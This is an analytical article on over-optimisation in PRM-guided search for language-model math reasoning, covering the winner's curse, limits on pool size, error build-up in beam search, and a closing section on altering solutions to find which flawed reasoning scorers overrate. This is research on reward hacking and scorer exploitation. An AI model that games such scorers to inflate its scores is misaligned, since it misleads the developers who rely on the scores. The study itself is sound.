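A search can choose well even when the winner's score is inflated. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies the choice among proposed changes to an AI system, gives a formula that divides the winner's lead into a real part and an error. Suppose that the candidates' quality and scoring errors are both normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The highest-scored of 16 candidates then scores about 2.5σ above the average, and half of that lead is real. With 64 candidates, the lead grows to about 3.3σ and half is still real, so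 the winner's quality and the error in its score both increase.

A score threshold produces the same bias even with only one candidate. If a prefix's true quality is one standard deviation of the scoring error (σ) below the threshold, the prefix passes about 16% of the time, and its scoring error averages about 1.5σ when it does.

### A limit on the size of the pool

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, used the bias to derive a largest useful number of candidates. Their pool contains one correct candidate and n − 1 wrong ones. All the wrong candidates have the same true quality, which is lower than that of the correct one by a gap Δ. The correct candidate has only one error, which averages zero. The best-scored wrong candidate has the largest of n − 1 errors, which averages about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). The expected scores of these two candidates are equal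 when this bias equals Δ, which happens at

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The limit, n̂, is about 2.6 candidates when Δ/σ is 1, about 8.4 when it is 2, and about 91 when it is 3. Dalal and colleagues conclude that developers should improve the scorer before widening the search, because a modest rise in Δ/σ raises the limit so much. They expect a search to help up to n̂ candidates and possibly do harm beyond that.

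The exact values depend on an approximation that is inaccurate for small pools. With the true average of the largest error, the two expected scores for Δ = 2σ are equal at about 28 candidates instead of 8. Dalal and colleagues also give a more accurate expression for the bias, but they derive n̂ from the simpler one.

A more serious problem with using n̂ as a limit is that choosing by score can still beat choosing at random above it. With nine candidates and Δ = 2σ, the pool is over the limit, yet the correct candidate has the highest score about 69% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice.

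Dalal and colleagues call their limit conservative because a real pool may contain several correct candidates and a beam search keeps more than one prefix. But assuming a single correct candidate also means that every candidate added to the pool is wrong, so enlarging the pool lowers the share of correct candidates even before the scorer rates them.

### A guaranteed chance of keeping a bad prefix

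Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, allow any number of viable prefixes. In their model, a score is the true value of the prefix, plus a fixed bias that can differ between prefixes, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Let Γ be the largest lead, before noise, that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one. For a pool with N* viable and N⁻ non-viable prefixes, their Theorem 1 is that

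$$\Pr(\text{a non-viable prefix wins}) \ge \Phi\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^{*}}\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^{-}}\right]$$

for any number λ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The proof sets a cutoff λ above the highest score any viable prefix has before noise. The first factor is the chance that no viable prefix has noise above λ, so that none passes the cutoff. Noise above Γ + λ is enough to push any non-viable prefix past the cutoff, so the chance that at least one passes is at least the second factor. If both events happen, a non-viable prefix has the highest score.

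With 2 viable prefixes, 14 non-viable ones, Γ = σ and λ = 0.5σ, the first factor is 0.691², or 0.478, and the second is 1 − 0.933¹⁴, or 0.620. Their product is 0.296, so a non-viable prefix gets the highest score at least about 30% of the time. Other values of λ barely improve the bound. If every viable prefix leads every non-viable one by exactly σ, the actual probability is about 56%.

In both cases the scorer does better than a random choice, which would pick a non-viable prefix 87.5% of the time. The theorem guarantees that a noisy scorer will sometimes fail, but it doesn't show that using the scorer is harmful or that a smaller pool would be better.

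In a second theorem, Joo and Klabjan address pool size more directly by assuming that each new continuation has a fixed probability of being viable. A larger pool is then more likely to contain a viable prefix, but it also has more non-viable ones that could receive a very high score. They conclude that the benefit of a larger pool depends on which effect is stronger.

### What a larger pool does if the policy stays the same

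In the simplest version of this model, choosing from a larger pool always gives a prefix of higher true quality on average. Let each candidate be viable with probability p = 0.25, independently of the others. Viable prefixes have a true quality of 1 and non-viable ones have 0. All errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, so Δ = σ.

With one candidate, the search keeps a viable prefix with probability 0.25. With two, both are viable with probability 0.0625, and exactly one is viable with probability 0.375. In a mixed pair, the viable prefix scores higher with probability Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. With two candidates, the search therefore keeps a viable prefix with probability 0.0625 + 0.375 × 0.76, or about 0.35.

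Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for any number of candidates:

$$P_N = N\,p\;\mathbb{E}\left[H(Y)^{N-1}\right].$$

Here Y is the score of a randomly chosen viable candidate, and H(y) is the probability that a candidate, viable or not, scores below y. Any of the N candidates can be the viable winner. That candidate must be viable, which has probability p, and the other N − 1 must all score lower.

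To see why P_N keeps rising, consider how likely a prefix is to be viable given its score y. In this example the probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+3e^{1/2-y}},$$

which is 0.35 at a score of 1 and 0.80 at a score of 3. It rises with every increase in y. Adding candidates raises the winning score, and so makes the winner more likely to be viable, even though its error is also larger on average. The same holds for finished responses, as Gao and colleagues observed.

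The decline that Dalal and colleagues predict therefore comes from holding the number of correct candidates at one. That assumption could suit a problem where the policy finds one good idea by chance and further samples add only bad ones, but it doesn't describe a policy that keeps producing viable continuations at a steady rate.

### Errors that do make a larger pool worse

Iyengar also shows that as the number of candidates grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct candidates at the top of the score range. If the few prefixes with the highest scores are mostly bad, a scorer can therefore do badly in a large pool even when it ranks most pairs correctly.

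The table compares four kinds of error. Each entry is the calculated probability that the winner is viable. With a single candidate, this probability is always 0.25.

| Candidates | Equal normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors | Larger errors on non-viable prefixes | One kind of bad prefix always overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
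| 8 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

**Heavy tails.** The heavy-tailed column replaces the normal errors with Cauchy errors of scale 1, which are extreme so often that they have no finite average. Viable prefixes still have a 1-point lead before errors are added. With normal errors, that lead helps identify viable prefixes among the highest scores, because an error above 4 is about 43 times rarer than one above 3. With Cauchy errors, an error above 20 is only about 5% rarer than one above 19, so a prefix that reaches 20 probably got there through a large error and is hardly more likely than any other to be viable.

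*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true quality plus an independent error, and proves general results about the average quality of responses that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, this average falls back to that of unselected responses if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the quality. The average rises without limit if the error's tail is light enough, as a normal error's is, and quality has no upper limit.

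Continuation value is a probability, so it has an upper limit, but the tail of the error matters in the same way. Errors with exponential tails lie between the two cases. If errors become e times rarer with each extra unit of size, and viable prefixes score one unit higher before error is added, the success rate in the example levels off at about 0.48.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of reward models for finished responses, but they didn't test a prefix scorer. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret but still consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for strings with very high scores and found only modest scores. They take this as good evidence that the errors have light tails too,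 though they couldn't measure the errors themselves and their search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

Many PRMs output a probability, so their scores can't have heavy tails in the strict sense. For these PRMs, it matters in practice how many of the prefixes scored very close to 1 are viable.

**Larger errors on bad prefixes.** In the next column, scores have mean 1 and variance 1 for viable prefixes, and mean 0 and variance 4 for non-viable ones. The scorer is right on average about both kinds, but a score of 5 is far more likely to come from a non-viable prefix. Success rises slightly up to three candidates, then falls below the 25% that a single sample achieves. Heavy tails alone don't cause a loss this large. If errors have the same distribution for both kinds of prefix and viable prefixes have higher quality, choosing by score can become no better than choosing at random, but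 it can't become worse.

Kwa and colleagues give a related counterexample in which the errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality, but only responses of middling quality have any error. The highest scores then go to middling responses, and strong selection brings no improvement. Because their own measurements had pointed to light tails, they attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues saw to some dependence between error and quality.

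Prefix scorers may well make larger errors on bad reasoning, since reasoning can go wrong in many ways and a scorer may recognise only some of them. *UniScale* (2026) reports a similar pattern in finished answers. Over 105,840 samples from 210 questions, the scores of correct answers were stable and those of wrong answers were widely spread. The scorer separated the two fairly well, with a random correct answer outscoring a random wrong one 81% of the time (an AUROC of 0.81). *UniScale* treats the scattered scores as reassuring because they look like random uncertainty rather than a systematic preference for wrong answers. In a large pool, though, random scatter is enough to give some wrong answers top scores.

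The evidence is indirect because the samples come from many questions. Part of the spread could come from differences between questions, which don't affect a choice among answers to the same question. Iyengar found such differences in attempts to fix software bugs, where the chance that a correct attempt outscored a wrong one was 0.79 across all tasks but 0.75 within a task.

**Shared errors.** The models so far give every prefix a fresh error. But branch B, the line that doubled 3x and forgot to double 7, would probably receive a similar score each time the policy wrote it in slightly different words. The last column represents a mistake of this kind. A quarter of candidates are viable and always score 1. Another 5% contain one particular mistake and always score 2, and the remaining 70% score 0. A viable prefix wins if the pool has at least one viable prefix and none with the overrated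 mistake, which has probability

$$0.95^N - 0.70^N.$$

The success rate peaks at about 0.62 with six candidates. Beyond that, the pool almost certainly contains a viable prefix, and further samples mainly make the overrated mistake more likely to appear. This case may be the most dangerous for a developer because the scorer looks excellent in small tests. It misjudges only one prefix in twenty, and a pool of four more than doubles the success rate.

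Errors can also be shared without lowering average success. Suppose that, on each problem, all viable prefixes share one normally distributed error, all non-viable prefixes share another, and there is no other noise. If Δ = σ, viable prefixes score higher on 76% of problems. On these problems, the search selects a viable prefix whenever the pool contains one, so a larger pool helps. On the other 24%, it selects a viable prefix only if every candidate is viable, so a larger pool hurts. Average success still rises from 0.25 towards 0.76 as the pool grows, so a developer who looks only at the average would miss the problems on which the search is getting worse.

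Joo and Klabjan leave shared errors out of their theorem, but they expect similar prefixes to share errors and base their proposed search rule on that expectation. Iyengar provides some direct evidence of shared errors in judging finished answers. Eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and a third of the answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. These answers were convincing in themselves, and using a majority of nine judge calls instead of one changed the success rate by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points.

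In the same collection of answers, all written by a 70-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of the highest-scored answers differs greatly between subjects. Iyengar chose the answer with the highest combined score from several weak verifiers. This answer was right 86 to 93% of the time on MATH-500, with 4 to 64 candidates, but only about 43% of the time on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A cruder method, which accepts or rejects each answer with one judge call and submits a random accepted one, was right 46 to 49% of the time on GPQA.

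### What happened when researchers widened a search

Dalal and colleagues tested their prediction on MR-BEN, a benchmark of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions using step-level beam search. At width k, the search generated k continuations of each of its k prefixes and kept the k highest-scored of the k² candidates. At width 1, the policy generated a single solution.

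They compared two scorers, the policy's own perplexity and the Math-Shepherd PRM. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, so low perplexity counted as a high score. With the PRM, the search used only the score of the newest step. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Policy | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
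| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

Widening the search to 4 with perplexity as the scorer made no real difference for Qwen and lowered Llama's results by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With the PRM as the scorer, all three policies improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The choice of scorer clearly mattered, and the PRM also helped outside mathematics, the subject for which Wang and colleagues had trained it.

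The size of the losses is less certain. Based on the published standard errors, and assuming the two widths are independent, Llama's loss is about 1.5 standard errors and Mistral's about 1.2, while the gains with the PRM are each about two standard errors. These standard errors include differences in difficulty between subjects, so comparing subject by subject might give a clearer result.

If the losses are real, random noise of equal size on every candidate probably did not cause them. A purely random scorer should leave accuracy about where it was. A loss suggests that perplexity scores either vary more for bad reasoning or tend to be better for it, perhaps because wrong reasoning can be fluent and predictable.

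Dalal and colleagues examined Mistral's answers to high-school biology questions and found that the two best perplexity scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of 2,770 selections. In one case, a path to the wrong answer beat a path to the right one by 0.009. Such close scores explain why the search gained so little, but not why it did worse than a single sample. In 25 questions that the search answered correctly at width 1 but incorrectly at width 4, the width-4 solution consistently had the better score. A search that selects for a score should usually produce that pattern, whatever the source of the scorer's errors.

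The experiment also doesn't test the formula for n̂, because Dalal and colleagues didn't measure Δ or σ for either scorer. They inferred that their ratio was low for perplexity because it brought no improvement, and at least about 2.3 for the PRM because accuracy was still rising at width 4, where the pool has 16 candidates. Developers could estimate the ratio separately on problems with known answers, as Dalal and colleagues suggest, and then check whether accuracy peaks where the formula predicts.

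Joo and Klabjan controlled the noise by adding independent normal noise to the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM during a beam search on 100 problems from MATH-500. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changed accuracy from 71% to 73%, a difference of two problems. Accuracy fell by 12.7% in relative terms at a standard deviation of 1.0, and by 16.9% at 3.0. The small further drop is what one would expect if accuracy was already approaching that of a random choice. Joo and Klabjan didn't vary the size of the pool, so we can't tell from this test whether more noise makes a smaller pool preferable.

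Dalal and colleagues tested the PRM only up to width 4, where running one subject with one random seed took about a week on a single GPU. If the PRM has a turning point, it lies beyond that width, so they did not observe the decline that their theory predicts for a search with a good scorer.

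## How errors build up when search prunes step by step

Step-level beam search chooses which prefixes to keep after every step. Once it discards the last prefix that could lead to a correct answer, better scoring at later steps can't help. A scorer that rarely makes a bad choice at any one step can therefore still ruin many long searches.

### Small losses over many steps

Joo and Klabjan work this out for a search that keeps one prefix. At any step, such a search can go wrong because the policy writes no viable continuation, or because the policy writes one and the scorer ranks a non-viable one above it. Let δ_t be a lower bound on the chance of going wrong at step t, given everything the search has kept so far. Then

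$$\Pr(\text{still viable after } T \text{ steps}) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\delta_t)\right].$$

If a search has at least a 5% chance of going wrong at every step, at most 36% of searches (0.95²⁰) are still viable after 20 steps. If the chance is at least 1%, at most 82% are.

The damage also depends on how the losses are spread across problems and steps. Suppose half the problems carry no loss and the other half carry a 10% loss per step. The average loss at the first step is still 5%, but about 56% of searches survive 20 steps. Many steps are also routine algebra in which every candidate is equally good, so a 20-step solution may contain only a few steps where the choice matters.

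Errors also build up in ordinary sampling, usually faster. If each continuation that the policy writes stays viable with probability 0.8, a single unguided solution is still viable after 20 steps only about 1.2% of the time, compared with 36% for guided search. But unguided solutions fail independently of each other, so with 39 of them, the chance that at least one is still viable is above 36%. Guided search can therefore be far better than one sample but worse than a large set of samples, provided that something can pick out the correct solution from the set.

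Almost every prefix is literally viable, because a policy can always write "that was wrong" and start again. The result is more useful if "non-viable" means that the particular policy would very rarely recover from the prefix. The bound is then approximate, and too pessimistic for policies that often correct themselves.

### Wider beams and shared ancestors

A beam that keeps w prefixes loses every viable one only if at least w non-viable prefixes outrank them all. For such a beam, Joo and Klabjan's bound for one step therefore uses the chance that at least w non-viable prefixes pass the cutoff, instead of the chance that at least one does.

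The effect can be large. The table shows the calculated chance that the search keeps no viable prefix from the earlier pool of 2 viable and 14 non-viable prefixes, where the viable ones score higher on average by one standard deviation of the noise.

| Prefixes kept | Choosing by score | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 88% |
| 2 | 35% | 76% |
| 4 | 16% | 55% |

These figures assume that the errors of different prefixes are independent. If similar prefixes share an error, as rewordings of branch B probably would, a beam of four can fill up with copies of one mistake.

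Even without such copies, a beam becomes less varied. If a search keeps four prefixes, samples four continuations of each, and chooses four of the sixteen at random, any two survivors come from the same parent with probability 3/15, or 0.2. After ten rounds, the probability that two survivors descend from different members of the original four is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Choosing by score usually speeds this up, because the continuations of an overrated prefix tend to be overrated too. The search may end with four solutions that share the same early steps, and if those steps are wrong, all four are likely to fail.

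### Why early scores are less reliable

The scorer also has the least evidence when search is choosing how a solution begins. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found that the correlation between a PRM's score for a prefix and whether the solution reached the right answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. Joo and Klabjan build the same pattern into their model by assuming that the noise never grows as the solution gets longer.

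Cinquin and colleagues suggest that the PRM has not properly learned which early steps deserve credit for the outcome. They may be right, but problem difficulty could also explain the decline. Solutions in their experiments averaged fewer than ten steps, so scores from ten steps before the end come only from longer-than-average solutions, which probably belong to harder problems.

Even a perfect scorer would correlate less with the outcome at early prefixes. Suppose half of the early prefixes have a continuation value of 0.6 and half have 0.8. These exact values would correlate with the outcome at only 0.22, because most of the outcome is still undecided. If the values later spread out to 0.4 and 1.0, the correlation would rise to 0.65 even though the scorer had not improved.

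This also limits the harm from early mistakes. If the search discards a prefix with a value of 0.8 and keeps one with a value of 0.6, its chance of success falls but is still good. Many early choices are probably like this, since Zhou and colleagues found that even solutions that end in a wrong answer have an average gain near zero at first. Early mistakes are serious when a line commits the solution to a wrong approach and the scorer misses it.

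### Search against independent sampling

Researchers say that a search "fails to scale" when it is less accurate than independent sampling with the same amount of compute, when its accuracy stops rising as its budget grows, or when its accuracy falls as its budget grows. The first result alone isn't evidence of over-optimisation, because a search can be less accurate than sampling while it is still improving. A levelling-off could be over-optimisation, or the policy may be unable to solve the remaining problems. A clear fall is much harder to explain without a fault in the scorer or in the search that uses it.

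Yu, Li and Wang (2025) give the fullest comparison with sampling in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter policies, based on Mistral and DeepSeekMath, for GSM8K and MATH. They guided beam search with either a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels or an outcome-supervised value model (OVM), which learns from final answers to predict whether a partial solution will succeed. The policy generated eight candidate next steps for each prefix the search kept.

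Yu and colleagues compared b finished paths from the search with b independently sampled solutions, for b up to 32, and ran each experiment three times. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct path. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led sampling by more than 20 percentage points at one path, but was behind at 16 paths and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, sampling overtook OVM-guided search at four paths and led by about 20 points at 32.

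MATH problems come in five levels of difficulty. For the DeepSeekMath policy, the table shows search coverage minus sampling coverage, in percentage points.

| Scorer and number of paths | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVM, 1 path | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| OVM, 32 paths | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM, 1 path | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
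| PRM, 32 paths | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

With one path, search helped most at the middle difficulty levels. Yu and colleagues note that this agrees with *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024). With 32 paths, the deficit was generally larger on harder problems. With the OVM, the deficit on Level 5 problems grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points when the researchers left that level out of the training data.

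Coverage is a suitable measure when a program can check every attempt, as with formal proofs. Elsewhere it overstates how useful sampling is, because a user who receives 32 different answers still has to choose one. It also counts right answers that a policy reaches by luck, and 32 separate attempts are more likely to include a lucky one than 32 related attempts.

However, this comparison favours search, because with eight candidates per kept prefix at every step, b search paths require roughly eight times as much generated text as b independent solutions. Search's large lead at one path is therefore over a method that generated about an eighth as much text. If both methods generated the same amount, sampling would overtake search sooner than it does in these figures.

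Yu and colleagues blame the scorer for most of the failures. In OVM-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates, they counted a prefix as valid if any of its sampled continuations (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer. They attributed a failed search to selection if, at some step, valid prefixes were available and the search kept none of them. Between 77% and 89% of failures fit this definition.

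These percentages probably overstate the scorer's role, because the test for a valid prefix is so lenient. Suppose each continuation on a MATH problem succeeds one time in 1,000, whichever of the 64 prefixes it starts from. No scorer could choose well here, because the prefixes are all equally good. Yet with 16 continuations per prefix, the analysis would record a selection failure about 52% of the time, because at least one of the 56 discarded prefixes would look valid and none of the 8 kept ones would.

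Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the one answer that the method finally returns, which matters more to most users. They used the mathematics policy Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its matching PRM, each with 7 billion parameters, on 23 problem sets ranging from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics. These are some of their results, averaged over the 23 sets.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens generated (millions) |
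|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by last step score | 72.7 | 82 |
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4 | 82 |
| Keep 1 prefix, 6 continuations per step | 71.6 | 56 |
| Keep 1 prefix, 20 continuations per step | 71.2 | 187 |
| Beam of 4, by newest score | 71.8 | 202 |
| Beam of 4, by cumulative score | 71.9 | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0 | 652 |

The two beam searches used about two and a half times as many tokens as best-of-8 and were slightly less accurate, but the differences were not statistically significant. The search with the fewest tokens used about a third fewer than best-of-8 and scored 1.1 points lower, a barely significant difference (p = 0.043). So for this policy and PRM, pruning by step scores was a poor use of extra computation, but it reduced accuracy only slightly.

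Joo and Klabjan's benchmark results are more favourable to search. They compared beam search with best-of-N, giving each 16 or 64 parallel solutions, using two small policies, a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and four sets of problems. With 16 solutions, beam search did better than best-of-N in one of eight comparisons and worse in six. With 64, it did better in four and worse in three. Several of the differences are tiny, and two of the sets contain only 30 problems each, but search does not appear to fall further behind as the budget grows.

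The difference from Yu and colleagues' result could come from how performance is measured. Under coverage, every extra independent solution counts in full. When only one answer can be returned, best-of-N also relies on the scorer to choose it, so the scorer's errors limit both methods.

### Gains that level off

Cinquin and colleagues also tested searching harder for high PRM scores. Raising the number of continuations per step from 6 to 20 more than tripled the tokens used and changed accuracy from 71.6% to 71.2%. They then designed an algorithm that keeps sampling next steps until another sample is unlikely to raise the best score by enough to justify the extra computation. Its two versions reached 70.5% and 71.4% accuracy.

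For 79.8% of problems, at least one of eight independent solutions from the same policy was correct, about seven points more than best-of-8 selection got right. A lack of correct solutions therefore doesn't explain this plateau. Either the search discarded the prefixes that led to correct solutions, or the scorer didn't rank those solutions highest at the end.

Yu and colleagues found a similar limit when they held the number of kept prefixes at 8 and increased the number of candidates. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. They also examined the first selection separately, with up to 256 candidate opening steps. As the number of candidates grew, the share of problems on which the scorer kept a valid opening step rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. A perfect selector would have kept improving, but partly because the validity test was generous and became easier to pass with more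 candidates.

### Accuracy that falls

The steepest decline appears in the beam-search tests of Zhou and colleagues, who compared PUM with three other scorers. All four use the same 4-billion-parameter base model. The PRM and the conditional reward model (CRM) were trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, and PQM was trained on the same pool of solutions as PUM. CRM connects each partial solution to its final outcome. The budget, which is the number of candidates at each stage of the search, ranged from 4 to 100. A search could last up to 24 stages, so the scorer could rate up to 96 prefixes per problem at the smallest budget and 2,400 at the largest.

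The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved on MATH-500 and that Qwen2.5-3B solved on GAOKAO2023, which is drawn from Chinese university entrance exams.

| Policy and problems | Scorer | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 20 | Budget 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH-500 | PRM | 43.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | PQM | 42.8 | 45.0 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | CRM | 50.2 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 65.6 |
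| Llama, MATH-500 | PUM | 57.4 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 73.6 |
| Qwen, GAOKAO2023 | PRM | 58.7 | 60.3 | 61.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen, GAOKAO2023 | PQM | 56.9 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Qwen, GAOKAO2023 | CRM | 57.9 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen, GAOKAO2023 | PUM | 61.0 | 67.0 | 68.6 | 71.4 |

On MATH-500, Llama's accuracy with the PRM fell from 43.2% at the smallest budget to 23.0% at the largest, while with PUM it rose from 57.4% to 73.6%. The drop with the PRM is about seven standard errors on 500 problems, so chance can't explain it. Accuracy with the PRM also fell on GAOKAO2023, from 61.6% to 42.3% for Qwen and from 41.0% to 27.0% for Llama, and both drops are far too large to be chance. Qwen's drop with the PRM on MATH-500, from 72.8% to 69.2%, could be noise.

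PUM had the highest accuracy in all 16 combinations of policy, problem set and budget, but its gains can also level off. For Qwen on MATH-500, raising the budget from 20 to 100 increased accuracy only from 77.6% to 78.0%, or two more problems solved.

The scorers differed less in best-of-N, where they rated only finished solutions. Zhou and colleagues tested pools of up to 128 solutions from four policies on MATH-500, GAOKAO2023 and the 2025 AIME, a hard American competition. PUM was best or close to best throughout, and its lead was clearest in large pools, where majority voting often stopped improving. The researchers also checked where each scorer placed its lowest-ranked correct solution and its highest-ranked wrong one. PUM did best on both, which fits its results in beam search at large budgets.

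### Other explanations for the fall

The PRM's target is only one of several possible causes, because Zhou and colleagues also calculated its prefix scores differently. For the PRM, they took the minimum score over the prefix's steps, whereas each of the other three scorers gave the current prefix a single score. A minimum cannot rise as a solution gets longer, so the safest way to keep it high is to add lines that can hardly be wrong, such as a restatement of the problem. A larger budget makes it more likely that one of the candidates will be such a line.

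The rule for combining step scores can matter. In Cinquin and colleagues' best-of-8 tests, the last, mean, minimum and product of the step scores all gave between 72.0% and 72.7%, while the sum gave 67.6% and the maximum 68.8%, so the minimum did no harm there. Zhou and colleagues chose the minimum because it did better than the mean in their preliminary best-of-N trials. But in best-of-N the policy finishes every solution before the rule is used to choose one, so a preference for cautious lines can't stop solutions from reaching an answer. In a beam search it can.

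The search also limited each solution to 4,096 tokens. At each of the 24 stages, the policy wrote in chunks of 64 tokens and stopped at the first natural break. If every stage ended after one chunk, the search would run out of stages at about 1,500 tokens. That is ample for a concise solution but might be too few for one that keeps explaining what it is about to do.

One of Zhou and colleagues' examples suggests that some searches did end without an answer. The PRM-guided search for the tangent line discussed earlier returned a 1,122-token solution. It contains no mathematical errors and reaches a correct equation for the line, but it stops while announcing that the final answer will follow. Their procedure returns a solution without a marked final answer only if no finished candidate has one, so the whole search must have failed to produce a complete answer.

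In Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, greedy best-first search lost accuracy mostly because it often failed to reach a final answer. It always extends the highest-scored prefix anywhere in the tree, so it can return to short prefixes again and again. It reached an answer on only 53% of problems, or 57% with a version meant to favour deeper prefixes. Its accuracy was 46% to 48%, so it was right on roughly 85% of the problems it finished, though these were presumably the easier ones.

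Over-optimisation can itself cause missing answers, however. If a scorer gives higher scores to text that never states a final answer, a stronger search will find more of that text and reach the length limit without an answer more often, which lowers accuracy. A longer limit might recover some of the lost accuracy, but the scorer would still favour such text. To separate the causes, Zhou and colleagues would need to count the searches that ended without an answer at each budget, and repeat the PRM's runs with the mean or last step score.

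The training labels alone are a less likely cause, because CRM learned from the same Math-Shepherd data as the PRM and its accuracy with Llama on MATH-500 rose from 50.2% to 65.6%. But the two scorers differ both in what they learned to predict and in how Zhou and colleagues combined their scores, and the comparison doesn't show which difference prevented a collapse.

A larger budget doesn't always make PRM-guided search less accurate. Joo and Klabjan used the average step score instead of the minimum, and their beam search became more accurate when they moved from 16 to 64 parallel solutions, in all eight combinations of policy and problem set. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.6% for one policy and from 63.2% to 66.4% for the other. Their PRM was also a different model, so the averaging may not be the reason.

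### Tree search with backed-up values

Monte Carlo tree search can return to a branch after a bad early score. The version that Cinquin and colleagues tested avoids early scores, because the averages it passes back up the tree come only from the PRM's scores for finished solutions.

This version had the best average rank of any tree search across the 23 problem sets, 3.26, close to the 3.13 of best-of-8. Its average accuracy of 71.2% was lower than that of best-of-8 mainly because of one set, MMLU-STEM, on which it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Such an isolated result looks more like a technical fault than bad search. Over the other 22 sets, tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 averaged 72.6%.

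Joo and Klabjan argue that Monte Carlo tree search has the same basic problem, because it still chooses repeatedly among candidates using imperfect scores. But their theorem assumes that lost candidates are never recovered, and a tree search with enough visits can return to them. Averaging also reduces independent errors, but not an error that the PRM repeats, which will recur when the search chooses its final answer.

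The protection also takes many more tokens. Tree search generated 894 million tokens, while best-of-8 generated 82 million. With as many tokens as tree search, best-of-N could have sampled about 87 independent solutions per problem instead of 8. Cinquin and colleagues didn't test best-of-N at that size, so their results show that tree search can match a method that uses far fewer tokens, but not that it would beat sampling with the same number of tokens.

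## Which flawed reasoning gets high scores

Search and training can only exploit errors that the scorer makes. To find those errors, researchers alter sound solutions or collect flawed ones and check which score highly. The policy doesn't change in these tests, so they reveal the scorer's errors before any policy has learned to exploit them.

### Rewording, wrong questions and false assumptions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two open PRMs, Skywork-7B and Qwen-7B. They had GPT-4o alter ProcessBench solutions or their questions in eight ways, and released thousands of before-and-after pairs as the benchmark PRM-BiasBench. Four of the alterations leave the mathematics intact and should not affect the score, while the other four break the reasoning or its link to the question and should lower it.

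Skywork-7B estimates the chance of success after each step, so Tiwari and colleagues used its score for the last step. Qwen-7B looks for the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score. The table shows the average change in these scores, which range from 0 to 1.

| Alteration | Qwen-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier text | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter text | −0.01 | −0.04 |
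| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

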